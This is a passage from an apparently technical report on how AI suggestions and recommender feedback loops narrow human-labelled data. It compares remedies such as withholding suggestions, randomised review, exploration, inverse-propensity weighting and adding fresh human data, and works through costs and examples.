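| 5% | 500 | 2.8 hours | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 2,000 | 11.1 hours | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 5,000 | 27.8 hours | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

Halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many unassisted labels. A desk gets the same precision by withholding recommendations on 1% of its tickets for a five-day week as on 5% for one day. At 5%, a desk with 200 tickets a day would need 50 days to collect 500 unassisted labels, so it has to withhold recommendations on a larger share or accept a rougher estimate.

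The 20 seconds is an assumption, and studies of time savings disagree. Most of Gutiérrez and colleagues' annotators worked faster with suggestions, but Schroeder and colleagues' did not. If a tool saves no time, withholding its suggestions does not slow agents down. The team can measure the difference by comparing how long agents take on tickets with and without suggestions.

Withholding suggestions may also reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of clear-cut tickets, agents were right 80% of the time alone and 86% of the time with a good tool, so withholding 500 suggestions a day would add about 30 wrong labels. With the weaker tool, which lowered agents' accuracy to 74%, withholding the same number would prevent about 30 wrong labels.

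Withholding a small sample of suggestions does little to improve the training data. In the ambiguous batch with a reliance of 0.6, billing makes up 80% of the log instead of 50%. Withholding 5% of suggestions lowers that share only to 78.5%, and lowering it to 65% would require withholding half of them.

A desk can get more from the same hours by withholding suggestions more often on ambiguous tickets. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 tickets are ambiguous. Withholding suggestions on a flat 5% of all tickets yields 100 unassisted labels for the ambiguous ones. Withholding them on 20% of the ambiguous tickets and 1.25% of the others yields 400, and the total stays at 500. The standard error for a 15% category among the ambiguous tickets falls from 3.6 points to 1.8. The software has to sort the tickets before any agent opens them, probably by the model's confidence. It also has to log each ticket's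 chance of having its suggestion withheld, because the tickets without suggestions no longer represent the whole stream. Some suggestions still have to be withheld in the confident group, since a model trained on narrowed labels will be confident about tickets that are really ambiguous.

### Reviewing a random share of the model's labels

A team might instead let the software label easy cases on its own and have people label the rest. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) presents a method called CARED that does this while limiting the errors. It is designed for pathologists, who label thousands of cells in a tissue image while a model proposes a type for each one.

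For each cell, the method makes a *prediction set*, a list of every cell type whose score passes that type's threshold. If the list has one entry or none, the software accepts the model's top label. If it has more, the cell waits for an expert, who gets the list as a set of candidates. Whatever the lists contain, an expert also reviews a random 10% of every batch. The method then adjusts a level α_k for each cell type *k*:

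new α_k = old α_k + γ_k × Σ (α − miss)

The sum runs over the reviewed cells that turned out to be type *k*. The miss term is 1 if the list left out the true type and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and γ_k sets the size of the step. If the target is 10% and two of ten reviewed T cells were misses, the sum is 10 × 0.1 − 2 = −1. The level therefore falls, the threshold for T cells drops with it, and "T cell" appears on more lists. The software then accepts fewer labels automatically.

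Because the reviewed cells are a random sample, their misses are representative of the misses among the others. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, wrong automatic labels make up no more than the target share of the unreviewed cells of each type, even if the mix of cells changes as the pathologist moves across the slide.

Tests of CARED used about 315,000 cells from pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, with labels derived from gene expression in place of an expert's. In lung tissue, up to 70% of cells skipped review. In the pancreas, the method sent nearly all endocrine cells to a person, because they make up only 2% of the sample and the model is unreliable on them. With only 1% of cells under random review, the overall error still moved towards the target, though more slowly. The tests replayed existing data, so nobody has yet measured how much time the method saves a working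 pathologist.

In the demonstration interface, the reviewer sees the model's label and corrects it if it is wrong, so the review labels are assisted. If reviewers followed the label 60% of the time without judging it, they would record only 40% of the misses. The method would then hold recorded misses at 10% while true misses ran at 25%. To fix this, a help desk would need to hide the model's label during the random review, which would make reviews slower.

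The target also applies to all the unreviewed cells, not only to those the software labelled, so if wrong automatic labels reach 10% of the stream and 70% of the stream skips review, one in seven of the automatic labels is wrong. CARED controls errors but doesn't restore variety, because every case that skips review gets the model's answer. A team that uses it should mark those rows as machine labels in the provenance record, so that nobody later mistakes them for human agreement.

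### Asking before showing

Agents could also choose a category before the tool reveals its suggestion, then change their choice if they wish. The log stores both answers. The suggestion on that ticket cannot anchor the first answer, but it can still influence the second. In the pathology study described earlier, people who had already committed to an estimate moved about halfway to the AI's on average. The desk can act on the second answer, but engineers need to train on the first to keep the variation.

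If the tool saves time by sparing agents the choice, asking them to choose first on every ticket removes the whole saving. At 20 seconds a ticket, the large desk would lose about 56 hours a day. Asking first makes more sense where people use the model as a second opinion, as the students with knee X-rays did, than where they use it to work faster.

The desk could ask agents for their own answer before showing the suggestion on only the random 5% of tickets. This takes the same 2.8 hours as withholding the suggestion, plus a few seconds per ticket to look at it afterwards, and it gives the agent a chance to catch a mistake before the customer notices it. But agents who know a suggestion is coming may put less effort into their first answer. The desk could check for this by withholding the suggestion completely on some of these tickets.

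### Leaving silence out of the labels

When an agent never touches the field, the log can store "no response" instead of the model's category. This closes the first route by which suggestions enter the labels and requires changing only the logging code.

Dropping tickets where the agent never touched the field leaves fewer labels and may introduce a new bias. In the batch of 1,000 ambiguous tickets with a reliance of 0.4, the log holds 700 billing labels. If 300 of the 400 agents who followed the suggestion never touched the field, dropping their tickets leaves 700 labels in total, of which 57% are billing. That is much closer to the unprompted 50% than the original 70%.

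But some agents who read the ticket and agreed with "billing" will also have left the field alone. If half of those 300 agents did, dropping every ticket with an unchanged field leaves 550 labels, and billing's share falls to 45%. The log now under-represents the model's suggested label, because only agents who disagree with it have to change the field.

Requiring one click for every category, including the suggested one, removes the asymmetry. If the click takes two seconds, it adds 5.6 hours of work a day at the large desk. It also makes accepting a suggestion take as much effort as correcting it, which matters because workers in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues made fewer corrections when they had to type the right figure. The log then shows more clearly what agents did, but an agent in a hurry can still click "billing" without reading.

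### Changing the display

When a site shows people a predicted rating, the ratings they give shift toward it. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) tested whether displaying the prediction differently would weaken this effect. Participants rated jokes after seeing predictions from a real recommender. The researchers had raised some of the predictions and lowered others by one star, and each group saw one of seven displays.

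| Display | Gap between ratings after raised and lowered predictions (stars) | Pull per star of change |
|---|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Vague number | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Stars only | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Yes or no | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The last column is half of the middle one because the raised and lowered predictions were two stars apart. The 0.35 found in the 2013 experiments is near the top of the range. No display removed the effect. It was about 0.27 stars smaller with graphics than with numbers, but making a prediction vaguer made no detectable difference. The ranking of the individual displays is less certain. Once Adomavicius and colleagues controlled for differences between participants, only the vague graphic and the yes-or-no display were significantly better than the precise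 number. The yes-or-no display may have done well partly because moving a prediction by one star doesn't always change a yes to a no.

A second experiment varied the formats of the prediction and the answer. When both were numbers, the gap was 0.79 stars, and when both were graphics, it was 0.70. When the formats differed, it was 0.49 or 0.55, about 30% smaller on average. Jesse Bockstedt, one of the researchers, suggests in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* that a site could display a percentage and then ask whether people loved or hated the item. This would reduce the prediction's influence on the answer, but each answer would also carry less information, at most one bit compared with up to 2.3 bits for a five-star rating.

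Removing the predictions altogether works better, since lists without scores had no discernible effect on ratings in the experiments mentioned earlier. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021) reports that this held both for personalised lists and for lists of the items with the highest average ratings. However, a film site that removes the scores takes away something viewers may use to choose a film. These experiments measured the effect on ratings, not the quality of people's choices.

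The result probably doesn't carry over to a help desk. A film viewer picks from the list, watches the film and then rates it, so the rating is separate from the choice, but a support agent's label is itself an entry on the list. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggested tags had a strong influence when shown in a plain line with no scores. Hiding the model's confidence removes one cause of rising reliance, but the suggested category will still influence the agent's choice.

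### Randomising the suggestion

A tool can vary its suggestions instead of weakening them. Choosing suggestions at random, in proportion to how often people pick each option unprompted, causes no expected loss of variety, as the repeated-retraining example showed. But this requires knowing those proportions, and the tool's own log is already skewed.

Vojnovic, Cruise and colleagues (2009), in *Ranking and Suggesting Popular Items*, studied this problem for tags and search queries. They analysed simple randomised rules for updating the list of suggestions, and tested them numerically on tag popularities from a bookmarking site. One rule ignores how often each tag has been picked. Whenever someone picks a tag that isn't on the list, that tag replaces a randomly chosen one on the list.

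The reason this works is clearest when the list has only one suggestion. The suggestion stays the same until an agent chooses independently, and that agent's choice becomes the next suggestion. Over time, the tool therefore suggests the four categories in the unprompted 50/30/15/5 proportions, even if it suggests only billing at the start, as long as reliance is below 100%. The labels that follow the suggestion then have the same mix as the independent ones, so the whole log does too. The desk would need a separate list for each group of similar tickets.

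The suggestion becomes less useful, matching the agent's own choice on 36.5% of ambiguous tickets instead of 50%. The large desk loses 270 matches a day on its 2,000 ambiguous tickets, or 1.5 hours if each match saves 20 seconds and a mismatch saves nothing. It loses almost no time on clear-cut tickets, because nearly all independent agents would choose the same category.

Randomising also preserves the overall mix of labels without making individual labels more informative. At a reliance of 0.6, the tool would suggest cancellation on 100 of the 2,000 tickets, and agents would file 60 of them that way whatever the customer wanted. Always suggesting billing would leave the same number of labels uninformed, but the resulting errors would all be tickets wrongly filed under billing. If filing a paying customer under cancellation triggers something expensive, such as closing the account, a team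 may prefer to always suggest billing and accept a less varied log.

### Showing people things the model is unsure about

A recommender that uses *exploration* gives some of its slots to items it doesn't yet expect the user to like, so that it can learn from the response. This widens the range of items people respond to, which changing the rating display cannot do. In *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Le and colleagues (2021) argue that recommenders inherently need to explore. They dispute the usual view that exploration makes the experience worse now and improves it later through a better model.

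Exploration tends to look bad in the standard test, where a company gives some users the new system and compares them with the rest. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google, reports that exploration often has neutral or even negative effects on engagement in such tests. One reason is that the comparison group benefits too. If exploration helps the system discover a good video, the system can recommend it to both groups, although only one group bears the downsides of exploring.

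Su and colleagues fixed this by splitting the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only the videos assigned to it. On a large short-video platform, the number of videos that reached a set level of positive responses rose by about 50% or more. Over three months, models trained on the exploration logs also improved user satisfaction. The study does not give the size of the short-term loss, which a smaller company would need to know before deciding whether it could wait for the gains.

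*Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* varied how much exploration over 600 people saw among their recommendations. The results suggest that some exploration has little effect on short-term satisfaction, and that the effect of larger amounts is not proportional. In *Exploration on Demand* (2025), an exploration method made recommendation lists more varied. The similarity between items in a list fell from 0.34 to 0.26 for users with long histories, and a score for how unexpected the items were rose from 0.67 to 0.73. But ordinary collaborative filtering, and a method that re-ranks its results for variety, both kept substantially higher relevance.

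### Limiting what the system amplifies

A platform can also show less of the items that the feedback loop promotes most. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model users who come to like items slightly more when the system already predicts they will like them. They prove that under mild conditions the process never settles, and the system's estimate of the user's tastes becomes more extreme at every step. In their simulations, one type of item made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue, and users who initially leaned towards that type saw more and more of it, however rare it was. Updating the user's profile more slowly kept the recommendations more diverse.

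The researchers worked with Facebook, where changing how fast a live recommender learns was not practical. They tested a blunter fix on videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. They picked users for whom such videos had averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week, and multiplied the videos' recommendation scores by 0.1 for half of them. Each group had about 37,000 users and the test ran for three weeks. The treated users saw progressively less of the material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. (Facebook's own summary drops the "up to".)

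Limiting amplified content did not reduce engagement in this test, and may have raised it. The test covered heavily exposed users and one type of video that many people find unpleasant after a while. Limiting thrillers for people who love thrillers could easily reduce engagement. Kalimeris and colleagues measured exposure and engagement, not the variety of users' responses, so the test does not show whether the next model would have learned from a wider range of labels.

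### Offering answers that differ

Chat companies usually collect preferences by sampling several answers from a model and asking a person to pick the best. Someone who would have liked a sort of answer that wasn't sampled has no way to say so. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025; a different Zhang from the CARED author) measured how much variation in preferences this method misses.

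Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. These values ranged from traditional and religious to secular on one scale, and from emphasising security to emphasising self-expression on another. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers fell at the secular and self-expressive ends, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

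A company that samples four answers from one of these models will usually get four of the same kind. On average, 15% of sets of four contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a security-minded one. Sampling more randomly did not reliably help. If every request were alike and the answers independent, each answer would have about a 4% chance of being traditional (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15), and a company would need 23 answers per request to get a traditional one in 60% of sets.

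Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write each set of four answers together and told it to make them "represent diverse values". Traditional answers then appeared in 60% of sets and security-minded ones in 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value.

They then checked whether a model could learn a preference from such sets. An AI judge chose the answer closest to a target value, the researchers trained models on its choices, and the same judge compared each trained model with the original. The trained models won about 70% to 90% of the comparisons when the answers were deliberately different, but little more than half with ordinary sampling, even from 21 models. The judge agreed with hand labels 86% of the time on the traditional–secular scale and 78% on the other. Using the same judge for training and evaluation allows a fair comparison of the sampling methods, but it doesn't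 show that people would prefer the resulting models.

The team then collected Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same case, which is rarely possible with ordinary product logs. The annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Producing four different answers costs a company little more than sampling four similar ones, so most of the cost is human labour.

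In a live product, this method would also give some users answers they find odd or irrelevant, whereas Zhang and colleagues worked with paid annotators who expected to compare answers. People's choices from a deliberately varied set don't show what they would have said unprompted. If every set contains one traditional answer and three secular ones that compete with each other, the traditional answer will win more often than it would in a set with two of each. A help desk that offers agents three different draft replies would have the same problem, and would still need agents to answer some tickets without drafts.

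## Correcting for suggestions during training, and what that costs

A better screen improves only the labels that agents give from then on. The existing log is still full of assisted labels, and engineers have to decide how much each should count when training the next model. Every correction needs information that the labels alone do not contain, and most corrections leave the model with less data to learn from.

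If a script has been keeping only accepted suggestions, engineers can restore the missing categories without collecting new data by putting the corrections back. But with a reliance of 0.6, 80% of the ambiguous tickets in the full log are still labelled billing, instead of 50%.

### Discounting accepted suggestions

With provenance, engineers can tell which labels agents accepted and which they changed. Training only on the changed labels excludes those that agents accepted without paying attention, but it distorts the mix of labels more than training on the whole log. In the batch of 1,000 ambiguous tickets, it leaves 200 corrections: 120 (60%) for account access, 60 (30%) for technical fault, 20 (10%) for cancellation and none for billing. Although all 200 are independent judgements, the total variation distance between their mix and the unprompted mix is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the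 untouched log, and the next model would never suggest billing. Corrections also cluster on tickets that the model handles badly, so the easy tickets would nearly disappear from training.

A better method keeps the accepted suggestions but counts each one as less than a full label. The right weight is the share of acceptances that came from an agent's own judgement:

(*A* − *a*)/*A*

Here *A* is the acceptance rate and *a* is reliance. In the ambiguous batch the weight is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25, so the 800 billing labels count as 200 and the mix returns to 50/30/15/5.

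The result depends heavily on the estimate of reliance. An estimate of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.5 and a billing share of 67%, while an estimate of 0.7 gives a weight of 0.125 and a share of 33%. A team can estimate reliance from a reference sample, but discounting then reproduces the mix already found in that sample. The method is more useful when a team can apply a measured reliance to similar tickets that have no reference sample.

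Each group of similar tickets also needs its own weight. Where the suggestion is plainly wrong, every acceptance comes from an agent who followed it blindly, so the weight should be zero. If engineers used 0.25 for those tickets as well, 27% of the weighted labels would still be wrong, down from 60% without weighting.

Discounting also reduces precision. Even if the team knows that reliance is exactly 0.6, its estimate of billing's share from the 1,000 tickets has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, which is as precise as an estimate from 250 unassisted labels.

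For tickets with one right answer, the model in *SURF* gives an estimate of how strongly an acceptance counts as evidence. In the earlier example, where agents are right 80% of the time on their own and reliance is 0.6, an agent accepts a right suggestion 92% of the time and a wrong one 63% of the time. One acceptance raises the odds that the suggestion is right, compared with any one alternative, by a factor of only 1.5. A correction raises the odds of the agent's chosen category by a factor of 12. The algorithm by Lockhart and colleagues combines such evidence into a probability for every label, and engineers can train on those probabilities instead of a single answer. On ambiguous tickets, however, the algorithm would treat reasonable minority labels as mistakes.

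### Giving unassisted labels more weight

A team with a reference sample can give the unassisted labels in it more weight than the assisted ones. Suppose the training set has 9,500 assisted and 500 unassisted labels. If each unassisted label has a weight of 19 and each assisted label a weight of 1, each group counts for half.

The price is a smaller *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

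*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

Here the total weight is 19,000 and the sum of the squared weights is 9,500 + 500 × 361 = 190,000, so the effective sample size is 1,900 instead of 10,000. The next table shows other choices, assuming one in twenty labels on ambiguous tickets is unassisted.

| Share of total weight on unassisted labels | Effective sample | Billing's share on ambiguous tickets |
|---|---|---|
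| 5% (no reweighting) | 10,000 | 78.5% |
| 25% | 5,429 | 72.5% |
| 50% | 1,900 | 65% |
| 90% | 617 | 53% |
| 100% | 500 | 50% |

A half-and-half mix removes only about half of the distortion. If all 10,000 tickets were ambiguous, the 500 unassisted labels alone would estimate billing's share with a standard error of 2.2 points, while the mix would be wrong by 15 points. The team would do better to ignore the assisted labels for these tickets.

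Assisted labels are worth including when suggestions have changed them only slightly. To estimate a label's share with the smallest mean squared error, the weight on the unassisted group should be

(*b*² + *s*_a²) / (*b*² + *s*_a² + *s*_u²)

where *b* is the shift that suggestions caused, and *s*_a and *s*_u are the standard errors of the share in the assisted and unassisted groups. For a 30-point shift, the best weight is over 99%. A half-and-half split is best when the shift is about 2 points. Unfortunately, 500 unassisted labels can barely distinguish a 2-point shift from no shift at all.

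He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, worked out how best to weight real and generated data over many rounds of retraining. Each new model learns only from a fresh batch of real data and a batch that the previous model generated. Weighting every example equally was never the best choice in the cases they analysed. When the two batches are the same size, real data should get about 61.8% of the weight, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

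The reason is easiest to see for a model that estimates an average. With *k* generated examples for every real one, the best weight *w* on the real data solves *kw*² + *w* = 1. When *k* is 1, *w* is 0.618. When *k* is 19, real data make up 5% of the examples but should get about 20% of the weight. The variance of the estimate then eventually settles at 0.20 times the variance from the latest real batch alone, compared with 0.51 times if every example counts equally. Generated data help because they carry information from earlier real batches that the engineers no longer have.

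This result holds only if the old model's errors are random. A tool that always suggests billing makes the same error every round, and giving unassisted labels 20% of the weight would leave billing at 74% on the ambiguous tickets. The formula fits much better when the tool draws its suggestions at random.

### Weighting by the chance of being shown

If the system influences which cases get a label, engineers can weight each label by the inverse of the chance that it would exist. For an average over *N* cases, the estimate is

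(1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*/*pᵢ*

The sum runs over the labelled cases, *yᵢ* is the label or rating, and *pᵢ* is the chance that the system collected it. Researchers call the method *inverse propensity scoring* or *inverse probability weighting*.

In the earlier example of five thrillers and five documentaries, the viewer's average rating over all ten films would be 3.1. Suppose the site shows each thriller with probability 0.8 and each documentary with probability 0.2. The viewer then rates about four thrillers and one documentary, and the plain average is usually too high, at about 3.6. With inverse weighting, each thriller rating counts 1.25 times and each documentary rating counts five times. The estimate is then exactly 3.1 when averaged over all the sets of films the site might have shown.

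Any single estimate can be far off. If the four thrillers have an average rating of 4, the weighted estimate is 4.5 when the viewer gives the one documentary a 5, and 2.5 when the viewer gives it a 1. The problem gets worse as the probabilities get lower. A documentary with a 2% chance of appearing would count 50 times, so its one rating could outweigh all the others. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this, but then the rarely shown items count for too little again.

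The same calculation applies to a help desk that withholds suggestions more often on ambiguous tickets. The earlier plan, which withheld them on 20% of ambiguous tickets and 1.25% of the others, produced 400 labels with a weight of 5 and 100 labels with a weight of 80. For a desk-wide estimate, the effective sample is roughly 154, compared with 500 if the desk had withheld suggestions on 5% of all tickets, regardless of ambiguity. The uneven plan is better for studying ambiguous tickets but worse for most other purposes.

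The weights are correct only if the probabilities are correct. The probabilities are exact if the system logs its chance of showing each item when it chooses. Otherwise someone has to estimate them, and Adomavicius and colleagues note that the results then depend on the estimation model and have high variance. No weight can correct for an item that had no chance of being shown. In the ByteDance ticket system, analysts could not vote on a ticket that the model had not escalated, so engineers would have to escalate a few tickets at random before they could use this method.

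Like any reweighting, the method can't undo a shift in the labels themselves. The help desk avoids this problem only because it applies the weights to unassisted labels.

### Modelling the feedback and removing it

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, extended inverse weighting to recommenders that retrain repeatedly. Their method, CAFL (causal adjustment for feedback loops), relies on the fact that a recommender influences its future data only through the recommendations it makes. The system chooses these using the preferences it estimated in the previous round, so it can log the chance of each recommendation. When engineers retrain the model, they weight each rating by the inverse of that chance. This changes only the training weights, so the method works with many existing recommenders.

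Many sites never recommend the same item to a person twice, so the chance of recommending it drops to zero after the first time. For those rounds, CAFL uses the person's rating from a round in which the chance was above zero. This assumes that people's ratings do not change over time and that recommending one item does not affect how they rate another.

Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL in two simulated environments, one that Chaney and colleagues had designed and one with users and films modelled on MovieLens data. CAFL predicted ratings more accurately than ordinary retraining, but usually less accurately than a model that learned from randomly chosen items.

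CAFL's effect on homogenisation differed between the two environments. In the MovieLens one, ordinary retraining made users' recommendations more alike than training on random data did, and CAFL reduced the similarity. In the other, training on random data made recommendations more alike than ordinary retraining did, and CAFL also increased the similarity, because feedback was not the cause. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the amount of data can sometimes matter more than feedback. A team should therefore check that feedback is causing the narrowing before correcting for it.

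In a further simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL lowered the mean squared error from 2.001 to 1.818, about 9%, and outperformed three other corrections. The conditions were favourable because the 100 items that the system ranked highest for a user were only ten times as likely to appear as the others, which kept the weights moderate. A site that always showed its top predictions would collect no ratings of other items to weight. The simulated users also gave honest ratings whatever the system recommended, so the tests do not show how well CAFL corrects for anchoring.

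Without any record of the probabilities, engineers can try to infer the system's influence from the ratings themselves. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start from a single table with a row for each user and a column for each item. They treat it as the sum of people's true ratings and ratings that the recommender induced. *Singular value decomposition* splits the table into patterns of taste, such as a liking for both horror and crime films, and gives each pattern a strength. In their model, feedback strengthens a pattern from σ_true to

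σ_obs = σ_true / (1 − ασ_true²)

where α is the strength of the feedback. When α is 1, a weak pattern with a strength of 0.3 grows only to 0.33, but one with a strength of 0.9 grows to 4.7. The method solves this equation for σ_true, which shrinks the dominant patterns back and barely changes the weak ones.

The formula needs five assumptions:

1. The recommender works by comparing items, using the ratings recorded so far.
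2. Users accept its suggestions at random with some probability.
3. Each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings stay roughly the same.
4. One constant, α, describes how the influence fades with each further round.
5. True patterns are weak enough for the total influence to stay finite.

Together, these mean that the recommender has not come to dominate what people do. Sinha and colleagues argue that the simple model is still useful for studying more complicated systems.

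Sinha and colleagues used their method to estimate what share of the ratings in real datasets showed signs of a recommender's influence. Two sets of joke ratings from a site with no recommender scored 4% and 5%. Three successively larger MovieLens datasets scored 28%, 30% and 38%, and Netflix scored 27%. In a music experiment, the group that could see download counts scored 15% and the group that could not scored 11%. This ordering is encouraging, but nobody knew which ratings a recommender had caused. Beer and wine ratings scored higher than food ratings, which surprised the researchers. They guess that features such as a wine's age lead people to similar ratings, and the method may be mistaking that genuine agreement for feedback.

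Retraining a recommender on the corrected ratings was left to future work, so the method has shown more promise for detecting feedback than for repairing its effects. The method also needs many people to rate the same items, so it can't be used at a help desk where each ticket goes to one agent.

Anchoring on a displayed rating calls for another correction, because the number itself has moved. If recorded ratings put 35% of the weight on the prediction, a viewer's own opinion is

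(recorded rating − 0.35 × prediction) / 0.65

When the prediction is 3 stars, the correction changes recorded ratings of 2.35 and 3.65 to 2 and 4. But it would also change the rating of a viewer who ignored the prediction and meant 2 to about 1.5, and dividing by 0.65 makes random errors about 1.5 times as large. The prediction's pull varies among users and items, so a single correction factor will overcorrect some ratings and undercorrect others.

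Adomavicius and colleagues describe a more elaborate correction, which assumes that people move towards earlier ratings that are close to the item's quality and away from those far from it. It improved predictions somewhat, but its developers had only conjectured that people behave this way. As of 2022, Adomavicius and colleagues said only that some of these corrections "show promise".

### Adding human data and keeping the old

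Besides correcting an existing log, a team can change what goes into each training set by adding fresh unassisted labels and keeping old data instead of replacing it. Both are common defences against *model collapse*, the decline of generative models that train on earlier models' output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) surveys both, along with evidence that the share of real data has to be high enough.

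How high depends on how the tool chooses its suggestions. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, analyse a loop in which each model generates data and people add μ fresh examples for every generated one. The mix of categories, θ, stops changing when

θ = (τ(θ) + μθ₀) / (1 + μ)

Here θ₀ is the human mix and τ(θ) is what the model produces at a given *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly it favours common answers. The formula also applies to the help desk, with reliance equal to 1/(1 + μ).

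- A temperature of 1 gives the random suggestions of case B, and the ambiguous tickets return to 50/30/15/5 with any positive amount of human data.
- A temperature near 0 gives case A, where the tool always suggests the most common label and billing settles at 80%. To keep billing within 5 points of 50%, at least 90% of the labels would have to be independent.
- At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales. Billing settles at about 78%, nearly as high as with the top answer every time.

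Marchi and colleagues prove that enough human data will keep the loop close to a stable mix, and that the amount their theorem requires rises steeply as the rarest category gets rarer. If the temperature is 1 and training is perfect, the theorem requires about 800 human labels for every generated one when the rarest category makes up 5% of labels, and about 20,000 when it makes up 1%. Any positive amount would be enough under those conditions, so these ratios are sufficient but not necessary.

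They also argue that earlier work understated the requirement when there are many categories, because it measured the straight-line distance between two mixes. With thousands of categories, that distance can be almost zero even if the mixes have no category in common.

Human data help much more when the model's errors are random. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a model that estimates the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. It keeps all its old data and cannot tell real examples from generated ones. They proved that the estimate converges on the truth if any fixed share of each new batch is real. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough, so a share of 1/ln(*t* + 2) in round *t* is sufficient, but 1/√*t* is not.

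The speed changes sharply once generated examples make up more than half of each batch.

| Generated share of each new batch | Extra data needed to halve the mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times as much |
| 60% | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

If a help desk draws its suggestions at random, the generated share equals reliance, so a reliance of 0.6 would slow learning a little and a reliance of 0.9 would nearly stop it. In the simulation, the error at a generated share of 90% also rises by about 25% before it starts to fall.

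Provenance records become more valuable as the generated share grows. With a million examples, 90% of them generated, training on everything gives the precision of about 100 real examples. Training on only the 100,000 real ones would be about 1,000 times better by that measure. When generated data make up less than half of each batch, the gain from separating them stays limited however much data arrives. The help desk can't get all of this benefit, because its provenance records show which suggestions agents accepted but not which of those they judged for themselves.

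Turgeman and Tirer then trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10 pictures. When each round included some real images, the generator always improved on its starting quality, and using generated images for a quarter of the training data did little harm. But when the generated share was large, the improvement stopped after some rounds, which their theory does not predict. They suggest that their simple training method or small model may be the cause.

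*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a seemingly contrary proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. The difference probably depends on whether the generated data improve along with the model. If their errors stay the same, some error will remain however much data is added, though it may be very small. For example, if 0.1% of the ambiguous tickets always went to billing regardless of their content, billing's share would always be 0.05 percentage points too high.

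Keeping old data has a similar weakness. It works well against random drift, and Turgeman and Tirer proved that even with no new real data, the mean squared error of the estimated centre never exceeds twice its starting value. But it only delays the narrowing caused by a steady push in one direction, unless engineers also give the old data extra weight. Suppose the help desk keeps 20,000 unassisted labels for ambiguous tickets from before the tool, half of them billing, and adds 10,000 assisted labels a month at 80% billing. Billing's share of the whole set is 65% after two months, 72.5% after six and 77% after eighteen. The old labels also become outdated as products and prices change, and He and colleagues point out that privacy laws such as California's may limit how long a company can keep them.

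Who supplies the human data can matter more than how much there is. Castro and colleagues added human data to the training sets of their simulated writing assistant, in the version where everyone has to use the AI. People's preferences started with a variance of 1. The variance of the outputs settled at 0.05 when half of each new training set came from the people with the most typical preferences, but at 0.57 when only 1% came from the people with the most unusual ones. About 80% of outputs were identical to the AI's default in the first case, and about 60% in the second.

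Typical people mostly supply what the AI already produces, so the variation that the loop removes has to come from unusual people. The added 1% directly contributes less than 0.1 to the variance of the training data, so most of its benefit is indirect. An AI that has seen unusual examples responds better to instructions from unusual users, who then bother to give them. The 1% matched the real share of people with such preferences, so it did not exaggerate minority tastes.

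This is a simulation with preferences on a single line, and in practice a team has to find the unusual users first. A company that picks them by their assisted labels will miss those who have already given in to the suggestion. A team could instead choose varied data without identifying anyone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) pooled 32,768 original images, 10,000 generated ones and 10,000 fresh real ones. Using entropy to select 40,000 of these for training produced a much better model than selecting them at random, and a better one than training on the original images alone.

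### What each remedy needs and costs

The routes in this table are the ways suggestions enter the data. Any numbers in the costs come from the worked examples.

| Remedy | Route it addresses | Data it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back corrections that a script removed | Selection before training | The full log | Almost none |
| Keep only corrections | Silence stored as agreement | Provenance | Loses 80% of the labels on ambiguous tickets and removes billing completely |
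| Discount accepted suggestions | Silence stored as agreement, careless acceptance | Provenance and an estimate of reliance for each group of tickets | 1,000 labels are worth about 250, and a wrong estimate skews the mix |
| Give unassisted labels more weight | Anything that changes the answer, including anchoring | A reference sample | Effective sample falls from 10,000 to 1,900 at equal weight, plus the agents' extra time |
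| Weight by the inverse probability | Responses only to what the system shows | Known probabilities, all above zero | Unstable estimates, with 500 labels worth about 154 in the uneven plan |
| CAFL | Responses only to what the system shows, over many rounds | The chance of every recommendation, and stable tastes | Little labour, but usually less accurate than learning from random data, and it can increase similarity |
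| Deconvolution | Recommendations that shape later ratings | One table of many users' ratings of the same items | Cheap to compute, but it needs five strong assumptions and has no tested benefit for retraining |
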